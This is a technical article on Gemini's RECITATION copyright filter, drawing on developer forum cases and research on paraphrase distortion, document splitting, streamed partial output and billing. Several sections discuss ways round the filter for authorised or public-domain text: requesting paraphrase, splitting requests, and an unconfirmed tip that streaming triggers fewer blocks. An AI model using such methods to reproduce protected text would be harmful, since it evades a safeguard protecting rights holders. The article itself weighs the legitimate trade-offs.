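Newer Gemini models ignore the temperature setting, but developers can still change what they ask for. A model told to paraphrase writes new sentences, which leaves fewer long runs of the source for a filter to match. In the thread *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?* (late 2024 at the earliest, judging by the models it mentions), one user advised a blocked translator to produce something "significantly different and synthesized, transformative". That advice works for some tasks but makes the output useless for others.

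### Which tasks can take new wording

Paraphrase works best for summaries. A tenant who asks about the pet rules in a lease wants a short answer in plain words and doesn't need the exact wording. But a paraphrase can't replace a transcript or a quotation, because both must keep the original words. A contract can be summarised, but rewording a clause may change the duties it creates.

Translation falls in between, because a sentence usually has several correct translations. The blocked translator was using gemini-1.5-flash to translate a Hebrew religious text. The citation pointed to a page on the Second Book of Samuel at Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, and marked nearly all of the first 1,908 characters as matching. The translator said that page covered only part of the passage. The model may reproduce a published translation of a famous text, and asking for a new one would lose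 little unless the reader wanted the familiar version.

Asking for a summary doesn't guarantee that the answer will pass. Daniel's legal assistant was blocked while summarising and analysing contracts. *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* describes a developer who wanted to query and summarise their own documents and got the same block each time they repeated a prompt. Neither developer reported telling the model to use its own words. Without that instruction, a summary can still copy a whole definition or key sentence.

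### The search-grounding case

Search grounding is a Gemini feature that bases an answer on web search results, so the model relies less on what it learned in training. Jonny, the developer in *Gemeni 2.5 models*, used it with two preview models from May 2025, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20. Both kept returning RECITATION instead of an answer.

Besides raising the temperature, Jonny removed the prompt's instruction to quote. This helped, but the blocks still came at an "unworkable frequency". Jonny then made the prompts as straightforward as possible, which helped a little more but not enough. That small gain doesn't fit well with Google's advice to make prompts as unique as possible, although Jonny gave no counts for any of the three attempts.

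The remaining blocks are unsurprising, because a grounded model has the web pages' text in its context and can copy a sentence without being instructed to. Many facts people search for, such as definitions and official descriptions, also have a standard wording.

Jonny complained that the filter seemed to be at odds with the purpose of grounding, and removing quotations does make an answer harder to check against its sources. A reader can check a quoted sentence by searching the source page for it, but checking a paraphrase requires finding the relevant passage and deciding whether the new wording is fair.

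Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much quotations help in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave fourteen models sections of four medical guidelines and 222 invented clinical questions, and told them to attach a short verbatim quote to each claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash attached an accurate quote to all 612 of its claims, allowing for small formatting differences, and the quotes fully supported 73.5% of the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%, mostly because they left out a detail in the claim.

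Even an exact quotation can therefore fall short as proof, but the reader can see where it does. The quotes in that test were also short. A grounded answer that paraphrases most of a page and quotes one decisive phrase would keep some of the benefit of quoting and give the recitation filter less text to match, though Jonny didn't report trying this.

### Explaining the task without changing the words

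Developers who need the exact words often explain the situation instead of asking for a paraphrase. This failed for the rights holders in *Encountering the finishReason*, who had stated their permission, described the task as optical character recognition and specified the answer's format.

The developers described recitation as the "functional goal" of their program. They asked Google for a setting to relax the filter for authorised content, a form of prompt that would signal mechanical extraction, and a whitelist of domains or content types that a customer may copy.

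Halas, a website owner, reported the same problem in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*. Halas was using Gemini to translate or modify material from the site, and every citation pointed to that site. Halas asked how to identify themselves as the owner, but the reply didn't provide a way. Explaining the situation hadn't helped with the centuries-old public-domain books either, although none of these developers ran a controlled test.

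### A contract clause, paraphrased

The following clause is invented:

> The Supplier shall replace defective Goods and refund the delivery charge within 10 business days, provided that the Buyer gives written notice of the defect within 14 days of receipt. The Supplier's liability under this clause shall not exceed the price of the defective Goods.

A model might paraphrase it like this:

> The supplier should replace faulty goods or refund the delivery charge within 10 days, as long as the buyer reports the fault within 14 days of dispatch. The supplier's liability cannot exceed the price of the goods.

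The two versions share no run of 40 characters, so the paraphrase would easily pass a filter that looked for 150. It reads well and covers the same points in the same order. It also makes at least seven changes that could matter in a dispute:

| Original | Paraphrase | Possible change in legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| shall replace | should replace | A duty becomes something closer to a recommendation. |
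| and refund | or refund | The buyer gets one remedy instead of two. |
| 10 business days | 10 days | The supplier loses about four days, because ten business days usually take two weeks. |
| gives written notice | reports | A phone call may now be enough. |
| receipt | dispatch | The buyer's 14 days start before the goods arrive. |
| liability under this clause | liability | The cap may now cover other claims, such as damage that a faulty machine causes. |
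| price of the defective Goods | price of the goods | The cap may rise to the price of the whole order. |

The buyer could lose the whole claim because of the change from "receipt" to "dispatch". If delivery takes five days, the buyer has nine days left to find and report a fault. If it takes three weeks, the deadline passes before the goods arrive. The last change favours the buyer instead. If one pump is faulty in an order of 100 at £200 each, the original wording caps the supplier's liability at £200, but the paraphrase could raise the cap to £20,000.

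A court might read some of these phrases in light of the rest of the contract and still reach the original meaning, but the parties would have something new to argue about. A summary for a buyer who asked only how to return a pump could safely leave out the cap on liability, but it would still have to give the right starting date for the 14 days.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether models can spot altered contract terms, contains a similar example. The original clause protects confidential information for five years, while the altered version protects it for a "commercially reasonable period". The new phrase sounds like ordinary contract language, but neither party can tell from it when the duty ends.

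Automatic comparison may not catch such changes. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing the French for "must" with "may" or swapping the insurer and the insured. On average, about 93% of the words stayed the same. Scores on seven common similarity measures fell by only 2% to 4% of the distance between an identical sentence and an unrelated one. A method that tests whether each sentence logically implies the other did much better, at 67%.

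Baral also had a DeepSeek model rate how well the altered sentences preserved legal meaning, and the average was 6.69 out of 10. Changing "must" to "may" scored 4.72, while the reverse change scored 8.02, although both alter the law. Baral made the edits by template and didn't ask lawyers to rate them. The results show how poorly the checks work, but not how often a paraphrasing model makes these errors.

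People with legal training don't agree about simplified clauses either. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of French insurance clauses paired with simplified versions written by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students rated how well each simplified version preserved the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. When Baral separated the ratings by student, three averaged 7.6 and the other two 4.3. The errors the students marked most often were omissions, like the missing "under this clause" in the invented example.

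### How often paraphrase changes the meaning

Researchers have measured how meaning changes when models paraphrase, edit or summarize text, but none of the studies here examined text that a model reworded because of a recitation block. A developer's own prompt and documents could produce better or worse results than these studies found.

The closest evidence is from a study of paraphrased scientific and medical claims. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, then checked whether each paraphrase sounded as certain as the original. The certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the findings, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. For example, one report gave a chronic lung disease as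 a possible cause of extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

GPT-5.4-mini judged the pairs without being told which text was the original. In a test on 240 pairs that 129 people also judged, its judgments matched the consensus better than the average person's did. The people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

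Larger models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, only slightly less than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed 29.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 18.6%. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%, but it was also the judge.

A stricter prompt can reduce the distortion without eliminating it. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty, the average rate for scientific findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the errors in the two directions, but many remained. Setting the temperature to 0 made the distortion worse.

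When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, 20% of them sounded more certain than the originals. After five rounds of rewriting its own output, 40% did. A developer whose first paraphrase isn't usable should therefore paraphrase the source again, not the first paraphrase.

A model asked for a light edit may still change the text substantially. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The expert's comments may have called for some changes, but students who revised their own essays after receiving the same comments changed much less.

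One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps".

Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, found that misinterpretation was among the most common errors when models simplified Vietnamese law, though the models tested were as old as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a summary combines several sources, a model can also attach a correct number to the wrong study. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, had two models search for cancer research and draft updates to a treatment guideline. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 20 of 23 trial results correctly,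 and OpenAI's o4-mini-high reported 16 of 26 correctly. The drafts also tended to overstate the evidence. The models had to find the studies themselves, which is harder than summarising a document the user supplies.

### Altered words inside quotation marks

Readers know that a paraphrase may differ from the source's wording, but they expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. If those words have changed, readers have no reason to look for an error, and the speaker appears to have said something they didn't. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, warns that attributing exact words to someone has legal implications and requires much more precision than a paraphrase.

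In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 organisations asked the free versions of four AI assistants questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study conducted with the BBC, reports that 1,053 of the answers contained direct quotes, and that 12% of those answers had significant errors in the quotes. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20% of 290 answers, and Copilot the lowest, at 4% of 190.

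Some assistants invented quotes, while others reworded real ones. A British union leader had said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity changed these phrases to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation" but kept the quotation marks. Compensation usually means money, whereas mitigation could include an offer of another job, so the rewording changed the union's complaint as well as its tone.

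Removing an instruction to quote, as Jonny did, may not stop a model from using quotation marks, but the words inside them may no longer be exact. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) offers some evidence on this. The researchers asked models to extract parents' concerns from interviews for special-education plans. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but didn't say the quotes had to be exact.

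Only 40.6% of the quotes from Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 46.9% of those from GPT-5.4 appeared word for word in the transcripts. Both rose to 59.4% when the researchers ignored punctuation. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0% with the same prompt. The test used only ten interviews, so the percentages are rough. In the clinical study, where the prompt demanded verbatim quotes, most models supplied them for over 90% of their claims. The tasks and languages differed, but the contrast suggests that asking for exact wording helps. Even with that prompt, only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's clinical quotes passed the check.

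A blocked request can lead someone to present a paraphrase as a quotation. In February 2026 a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica gave a blog post to an AI tool, which refused to process it because it described harassment. The reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. According to the reporter's statement in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, ChatGPT paraphrased the blogger's words, and the reporter didn't check the result against the original. Ars Technica printed the paraphrase as direct quotation and then withdrew the article. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) called this "a serious failure of our standards". The first tool blocked the post because of its subject, not because of a text match, but a developer who switches tools or prompts after a recitation block could make the same error.

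Working from summaries creates a similar risk. Columbia Journalism Review reported that 15 of 53 newsletter posts by Vandermeersch, an experienced journalist, contained quotes that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Vandermeersch had used AI tools to summarise reports, then written from the summaries, and said the words should have appeared as paraphrases. The reviewer, whom one post had misquoted, replied that this was too generous because there had been no such words to paraphrase.

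A developer who changes a prompt to ask for a paraphrase instead of a quote should also tell the model to leave out quotation marks, and have a program compare any text still in quotation marks with the source.

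## Does splitting a document into smaller pieces help?

Splitting a document limits how much output each recitation block stops, though the text that triggers the block remains. Gemini can handle documents of up to 1,000 pages, according to Google's *Document understanding*, so a developer can send a whole book in one request. A match on any page can then stop the entire answer. If the developer sends each page separately, the same match stops only the answer for that page.

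### What one match costs

*New RECITATION false positives in public domain works* gives a rate of one blocked page in 50. Suppose that each page of a 100-page book independently carries this risk, and that a block loses everything in its request. A request of n pages then finishes only if no page triggers the filter, which has probability 0.98^n. A single request for all 100 pages has about a 13% chance of finishing.

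| Pages per request | Chance that a request finishes | Average blocked requests per book | Average pages lost per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.9 | 87 |
| 25 | 60% | 1.6 | 40 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 98% | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the book contains two matching pages on average, and the chance of getting through it without a block is 13%. Smaller requests produce slightly more blocks, because two matches in one long request cause only one block. At the poster's earlier rate of one page in 2,000, a 100-page request would finish 95% of the time, so splitting it would help little.

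The 13% depends on pages being blocked independently, which may not be the case. If one book in ten had 20 blocked pages and the others had none, the average would still be one page in 50, but nine books in ten would finish in a single request. If every book had exactly two pages that always failed, none would finish in a single request. In both cases, single-page requests would lose an average of two pages per book.

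Retries also take less processing with single-page requests. If a blocked page fails again 90% of the time, as the poster's did, a 100-page request containing two such pages has about a 1% chance of passing on the next attempt, and each attempt processes all 100 pages. With single-page requests, the developer resends only the two blocked pages. The poster counted and reran individual pages, so they probably had this advantage already.

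### Two developers who changed the size of a request

In the undated thread *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a developer using gemini-1.0-pro-001 traced the blocks to one day's data. The developer got an answer after changing the number of JSON objects (structured records) in the request, but had also changed how the program ran requests in parallel and had rerun the code repeatedly. Any of these could have been the reason it worked. The developer didn't say whether the number of records went up or down.

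A log from 18 June 2026 shows splitting fail for half of a chunk. The program in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* was labelling accounting entries. After three blocks on a chunk of 500 records, it cut the chunk in half. One half was blocked three times, so the program split it into two pieces of 125 records, and each of those was also blocked three times. That made twelve blocked requests in under eight minutes. The log shows no block for the other 250 records, so the first split probably worked for them.

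Halving can also show where the problem is. If a single record had caused the block, one of the two smallest pieces should have passed. Neither did, so probably either both pieces contained a match or the instructions and label lists sent with every piece contributed. The instructions and lists can't have been the whole cause, because other chunks passed with them.

An empty answer may have nothing to do with recitation, so a developer should check the finish reason before splitting anything. The undated *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report* describes five PDFs of 36 to 43 pages for which the API kept returning no text, even after the developer re-split the files to keep them under 45 pages. The five failures produced no error message, while 45 other files worked. The same five files also worked in AI Studio, so their length probably wasn't the problem.

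### The instructions, sent again each time

Splitting the request also increased the total number of prompt tokens. According to the accounting log, the original request had 58,851, while its two halves had 35,274 and 35,361, or 70,635 together. The extra 11,784 tokens must be the instructions and label lists, which the program had to send twice. Splitting one half again added exactly 11,784 more.

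Four requests of 125 records would therefore use about 94,200 prompt tokens, 60% more than one request of 500. Fifty requests of ten records would use about 636,000, nearly eleven times as many as the single request. The overhead is much smaller when the instructions are short, as they can be for transcribing a page.

### Errors at the joins

A page break can fall in the middle of a sentence, a word or a table row. *MinerU-Popo* (2026) introduced a model that repairs such breaks, and its instructions for tables list hyphenated words, incomplete phrases, and split dates or numbers as reasons to join two cells. If "12," is at the bottom of one page and "500" is at the top of the next, a program that doesn't join them will add 12 and 500 to the column's total instead of 12,500.

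*MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report* (2025) distinguishes tables that repeat their header on the new page, tables that continue without one, and tables with a row split across the two pages. Pasting the pages together leaves a second header among the data in the first case and a broken row in the last. Where the header is missing, a model that receives only the second page has to guess what the columns contain.

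Models have had trouble with these joins even when they had both pages. *DocSEAM* (2026) reports that nearly all existing models failed to rejoin text and tables on the multi-page test introduced in *MPDocBench-Parse* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Some newer models do better. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Baidu, scored models on the same test using a measure similar to the character error rate, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.070 on ordinary text and 0.232 on text that crossed a page break. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.081 and 0.122, and it did slightly better on tables that crossed a page break than on tables in general.

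A developer who sends single pages gives up this improvement, because no request contains both sides of the break. One remedy is a second pass. The model in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) transcribes each page separately, then receives two neighbouring page images with their transcripts and rebuilds any table that runs across them. With Gemini, the second pass would produce another long answer for the recitation filter to check. Ordinary code can join tables without generating new text, and systems with hand-written joining rules scored higher on split tables than the model in *DocSEAM*.

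Some developers let the pieces overlap so that no text is lost where they meet. The overlapping text then appears twice in the output, and a program has to find and remove the copy, as *FinixDoc* (2026) does for very long financial pages. A crude program can also delete lines that repeat in the source, such as the refrain of a hymn or two identical payments on a bank statement.

### Translations and summaries made in pieces

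Splitting a document can make its translation inconsistent. A model translating a contract into German might call the supplier "Lieferant" in one piece and "Anbieter" in the next, and a reader could take them for two different parties. But splitting can also improve the translation overall. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on talks translated from English into six languages. It scored 25.9 for similarity to human translations when it translated whole documents and 30.0 when it translated chunks of roughly 256 to 512 tokens. When translating into English, it scored about the same either way.

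Wang and colleagues found that models trained on whole documents generally used terminology more consistently than models trained on chunks. Adding the previous chunk's source text to the request made little difference. In one comparison, consistency went from 79.2% to 79.1% for translations out of English and from 89.9% to 90.6% for translations into English. The request didn't include the previous chunk's translation, so the model had no record of the terms it had used there.

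The translation program in *Agentic AI Translate* (2026) carries context between chunks by adding established terms, a running summary of 50 to 150 words and the preceding chunk to each new request, which makes the prompt longer. The system in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) used a glossary and split documents only at line breaks, into chunks of about 500 words, but some translations still had missing clauses and errors in grammatical agreement. Its developers ran an automatic check on every chunk and retranslated line by line the few that failed.

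Summaries can also lose context between sections. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write detailed reviews of long papers from their transcripts, either in one go or section by section, and averaged the results over five runs. For a 53-page paper on fairness in AI, the section-by-section reviews covered 50% of the facts on a checklist, up from 36% for the single reviews, but unsupported claims rose from about 16 to 32. For an 80-page paper on solar cells, coverage stayed at about 83% while unsupported claims rose from about 5 to 17. Li and Shi attribute some of the added errors to context lost between sections, though the joined reviews were also longer, which left more room for mistakes.

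They also asked the model to merge the section reviews into one. In a single run on the solar-cell paper, the merged review covered only 10% of the facts, while the section reviews placed one after another covered 82%. A program should therefore join the section reviews without asking the model to rewrite them.

### A runaway transcript and a missing half

The study's most useful evidence on splitting came from preparing for the reviews, when Li and Shi needed complete transcripts of ten recordings and ten papers. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to transcribe a 104-page NASA report in one request. The model got stuck writing dots when it reached the table of contents, where rows of dots lead to the page numbers. Its output contained about 56,000 "words", of which only 264 were real, and had markers for six of the 104 pages.

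Sending one page per request, with a limit of 8,192 output tokens, fixed the problem. The limit also stopped a loop on one page from using up the output for the rest. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found that models often collapsed in a similar way on long rows of dots.

A developer can usually tell such a loop from a recitation block by the finish reason. LlamaIndex's *Engineering Insights* explains that a loop in Gemini normally runs until it ends with MAX_TOKENS.

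Splitting worked less well for the recordings. Li and Shi cut the audio into 30-minute pieces with five seconds of overlap. The transcript of one piece, from a technical meeting, had 1,981 words instead of about 4,368. It broke off mid-sentence, and the response included no warning that more than half was missing. Li and Shi attribute this to the server cutting off the output.

Neither the runaway transcript nor the missing audio was a recitation block. Li and Shi encountered the filter separately, when Gemini 3 Flash returned empty transcripts for copyrighted recordings, and they couldn't include that model in the comparison.

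After the audio failure, they added an automatic check that compares each piece's word count with the expected count. The expected count for the damaged piece works out to about 146 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate. A developer without a reference transcript could estimate the expected count from neighbouring pieces, then rerun or inspect any piece that falls far short. This would raise some false alarms, because a recording may contain a long silence and a page may be mostly photographs.

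The check needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Another NASA report in the study averages about 267 words a page, so at that rate the 104-page report would have about 28,000 words. The runaway output had 56,000 "words" and would have passed a check with only a lower limit. Counting page markers would have caught it, because 98 were missing.

Extracted tables need a row count to catch missing data. In the undated thread *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite comes back with early response*, a developer was extracting transactions from a seven-page bank statement. The output for the second page had only two of about 70 rows, and three later pages were also incomplete. Every page had the finish reason STOP, including the complete ones, so a program that relied on that field would have accepted them all.

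Word counts reveal only large losses. A missing twelve-word sentence would shorten the half-hour transcript by less than 0.3%, and a wrong word wouldn't change the count at all, so checking exact wording requires a closer comparison with the source.

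## What happens to text already streamed, and who pays for a blocked answer?

If a developer asks Gemini for a whole answer at once, a blocked answer arrives without any text, so there is nothing to clean up. If the developer streams the answer, part of it may already be on the user's screen when the recitation block occurs. The service can't take that text back, so the developer has to plan what the program will do with it.

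### What the user has seen when the block arrives

On Gemini's older interface, the one that returns a finish reason, the early chunks of a streamed answer look the same whether or not a block is coming. The last chunk reports the block but contains no instruction to delete the earlier text.

Some monitoring software also records the block as a success. A web server sends its status code before the body of the response, so a stream that has started has already returned 200, the code for success, and a later block can't change that. In the forum thread *FinishReason - HTTP CODE and JSON response*, a developer asked which status code comes with three other kinds of block and was told it was 200, with the reason given in the body. RECITATION appears in the same field as those reasons, so the answer probably applies to it too.

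When the newer Interactions API blocks an answer, it returns an error code instead of a finish reason. In a streamed request, it reports the block as an event of type `error`. Errors in non-streamed requests come with an HTTP status code, but Google's list gives none for `recitation`. Ordinary error handling should catch an error more easily than a finish reason, but it may also discard the text that arrived before the error. Google doesn't say what developers should do with that text.

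Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter streamed text. By default, the service holds the model's output in a buffer, checks it and releases it in pieces, so the user sees only text that has passed. With the asynchronous filter, the service sends each token immediately and checks the text afterwards, so a warning may come up to about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) late.

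Microsoft's example of a late warning is a request to an old GPT-3.5 model for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The song's opening words arrive one token at a time. The service then reports that the text contains no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm, and only afterwards sends the finish reason `content_filter`, with a note that it detected protected text. The final message also places the flagged text between characters 65 and 1,056, counting from the start of the prompt. A program can use these approximate positions to remove the text from the screen, as Microsoft recommends.

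| Service | What the user may have seen | How the block arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, older interface, not streamed | Nothing | Finish reason RECITATION with no text |
| Gemini, older interface, streamed | Everything sent before the block | Last chunk with empty content and RECITATION |
| Gemini Interactions API, streamed | Everything sent before the error | Error event with the code `recitation` |
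| Microsoft, default streaming | Only pieces that passed the check | An error in place of the next piece |
| Microsoft, asynchronous filter | Text that the filter later flags | Finish reason `content_filter`, with positions |

Developers who use the faster mode lose some legal protection. Since May 2024, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* has excluded from coverage any text that the asynchronous filter flags after the user has seen it. It covers flagged code only if the customer complies with the licence that Microsoft cites.

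Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that developers can set protected material detection to report matches without blocking them. The response then has `detected` set to true and `filtered` set to false, and the answer finishes normally. A program that deletes text whenever `detected` is true would throw away these complete answers.

### Keeping, hiding or deleting the fragment

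Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide to the safety filters on its Claude models, tells developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. Those filters look for dangerous requests rather than recitation. After a false positive, whether it is better to keep or discard the partial output depends on the task.

A partial transcript of a public-domain page is still useful, because the sentences that arrived are as accurate as they would have been in a complete answer. The developer may also have paid for them. The program can save them, mark the page as incomplete and leave the rest for another method.

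A summary blocked partway through can mislead. Suppose a tenant asks about leaving early and the assistant streams "You can end the lease after six months." The block then cuts off the next sentence, which would have said that the tenant must first find a replacement. The fragment ends with a full stop, so it looks like a complete answer. A clear warning that the answer is unfinished might be enough for a recipe, but for legal advice it's safer to remove the text from the screen.

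Structured data needs even more care. A list of transactions that stops halfway usually lacks its closing brackets, so a program can't read it. Some programs add the missing brackets, and the partial list can then be read as if it were complete. A program should check the finish reason before making this repair.

Chat programs normally send the earlier conversation with each new question. If the program stores the fragment as a finished answer, the model will receive it as one and may build on it. It's better to leave the fragment out of the history or label it as cut off.

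Even when the user shouldn't see the fragment, the developer may want to keep it in a private log. Its last few lines can show whether the model was copying a clause or writing its own summary when it was blocked. The match is likely to be accidental only if the model was writing its own summary.

### The legal assistant's missing field

A log of the text written before each block would have been useful to Daniel, whose legal assistant program summarised its users' own documents. The program put long stretches of those documents into the prompt word for word. Daniel reported that blocks on gemini-3-flash-preview were recurring more and more often. His post doesn't include any of the text the program had written before a block, so it's unclear whether the model was quoting.

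The blocked request had 255,707 prompt tokens and 347 output tokens. At four characters per token, the output was nearly 1,400 characters, or two or three paragraphs. The user may have seen less, since the count could include text that Google generated but never sent.

The final chunk then caused a second failure. Daniel's program used the AI SDK, a code library from Vercel that gives developers one way to call many different models. The library checks each response for expected fields, including `role`, which identifies who wrote the content. The final chunk's `content` field was empty, so it had no `role`. The library therefore raised an `AI_TypeValidationError` and never passed on the finish reason.

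Google had sent the correct explanation, but Daniel's program received only an error about a missing field. Such an error makes a recitation block hard to distinguish from a damaged response. A program that handles the block as a damaged response will probably resend the whole prompt.

The response in *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* has the same empty `content` field as Daniel's, with the finish reason RECITATION beside it and no explanatory sentence. A poster in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* reported that an older Google library also raised a validation error on blocked answers.

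The fix is for the library to treat `content` and `role` as optional and read the finish reason first. Until it does, developers can catch the validation error and look for the finish reason in the raw response. To test for the problem without waiting for a real block, they can feed the program a saved blocked response and check what the user would see.

Daniel asked Google whether the missing `role` was intended, and whether frequent blocks could affect an account's standing or limits. The second is a reasonable worry for a business whose ordinary work keeps triggering a copyright filter, but Google's public guidance on billing and errors doesn't address it.

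### Does streaming trigger fewer blocks?

One poster in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* recommended streaming because "it will detect way less recitation" than requesting the answer all at once. The post gives no counts, model version or explanation. Another poster asked whether they needed to stream even simple chat answers, but nobody in the thread answered or confirmed the tip.

Streaming could reduce blocks if Google checks a streamed answer in small pieces, because a match that ran across two pieces might go undetected. The number of blocks may also be unchanged, and the filter may only seem more lenient to someone who used to get an empty answer and now gets three paragraphs before the stop.

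Daniel's case is evidence against relying on the tip, since the legal assistant streamed its answers and still had them blocked. It doesn't disprove the tip, because Daniel didn't report how often the same requests failed without streaming. The two posts also concern models about two years apart.

A developer could test this by sending the same prompts to the same model with and without streaming and comparing the finish reasons. A stream that ends in RECITATION should count as blocked, however much text came first. With ordinary pages, telling a block rate of 2% from one of 1% would take about 2,300 requests each way, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With pages known to fail about 90% of the time, about 60 requests each way would be enough to detect a fall to 70%.

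If a streamed response is blocked late, the developer keeps the text that has already arrived. This is useful for a transcript, whether or not the tip is right.

### Published billing rules

Google has two current rules on charging for failed requests, and neither mentions blocked answers. *Billing*, the guide for the Gemini API, says that Google doesn't charge for tokens when a request fails with a 400 or 500 error, though the request still counts against the user's quota. For Google Cloud customers, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* says that Google charges only for requests that return status 200.

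Blocked answers on the older interface reportedly return status 200, so the exemption for errors doesn't cover them and Google probably charges for them. It may not, because a rule that Google charges only for requests with status 200 doesn't mean that it charges for all of them.

In the Interactions API, a non-streamed request blocked for recitation should be free if it returns a 400 error. But a streamed request has already returned 200 by the time the `recitation` error arrives, and Google doesn't say whether streaming makes the same block cost more.

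Google had a clearer policy for PaLM, the model family before Gemini. If Google filtered a response, it charged only for the input. Its current Gemini guidance doesn't repeat that rule. Under a newer rule for timeouts, which takes effect on 13 November 2026, Google Cloud customers pay for Gemini 4 answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out, as long as the tokens can be retrieved. This affects developers who ask for a whole book in one answer, but it doesn't apply to recitation blocks.

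Forum advice doesn't settle whether blocked answers are billed. Ngyn_An raised the broader question in *Are failed or pending requests using OpenAI-compatible Gemini API endpoints billed?* The reply said that a request may count towards usage if the server has processed it, even if it then fails. That agrees with the likely reading of Google's rules, but the reply was tentative and addressed failures in general.

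When an answer stops with `content_filter`, Microsoft charges for the prompt and all the output generated before filtering, in both streaming modes. In the default mode, this seems to include buffered text that never reached the user. If the filter rejects the prompt, Microsoft still charges for evaluating it, even though the request returns a 400 error.

In April 2026, Microsoft still told customers in its general cost guide that they would pay whenever the service had done any processing, and gave a content-filter error as an example. By May, Microsoft had revised the guide to say that status codes alone don't determine the charge. It now tells customers to treat the invoice and the meter records, which log billable usage, as authoritative.

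Anthropic also has an explicit billing rule, though it applies to safety refusals. If a refusal comes partway through a stream, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already streamed. If a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it when it concerns biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for early refusals concerning cybersecurity, where harmless work also triggers the filter.

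That distinction would suit recitation blocks well. A provider that knows a filter makes many mistakes could choose not to charge for answers the filter cuts short, so developers of public-domain archives would no longer pay for the provider's errors. No provider has announced this for recitation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists copyright problems with an input separately, as 400 errors.

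OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule on charging for blocked answers. *Cost for failed GPT requests*, a thread on its forum, discusses other failures. One user there believed that OpenAI charges for a request that times out, because the model has already done the work, but not for one rejected because the service is overloaded.

### A token count is not an invoice

Every blocked response in these cases came with token counts, but the counts don't show whether the developer was charged. In Anthropic's own example, an early refusal in the cybersecurity category has 412 input tokens in the usage field but costs nothing under Anthropic's rules.

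Google also counts blocked text inconsistently. It counted no output for johann-petrak's blocked sample request in 2024, but 347 tokens for Daniel's streamed answer. The difference could be due to streaming, a change in how Google counts, or johann-petrak's request being blocked before the model had written anything.

A developer could find out what Google charges for a blocked request by sending one from a project with no other traffic and then checking the bill. A long prompt works best, since the charge for a short one may be too small to notice. Google's cost graphs can take up to 24 hours to update. Anthropic warns that monitoring only error rates will miss refusals that return status 200, and the same is true of recitation blocks on Gemini's older interface. A program should log these responses separately, with their token counts.

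### What the legal assistant's block would cost

The list price of gemini-3-flash-preview is $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, according to Google. If Google charges for everything it counted, Daniel's request cost:

255,707 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 + 347 × $3.00 / 1,000,000 = $0.1279 + $0.0010 = $0.1289

That is about 13 cents, and the prompt accounts for 99% of it. Three retries that failed the same way would bring the total to about 52 cents. The old PaLM rule, which exempted the output from charges, would have saved Daniel a tenth of a cent per attempt.

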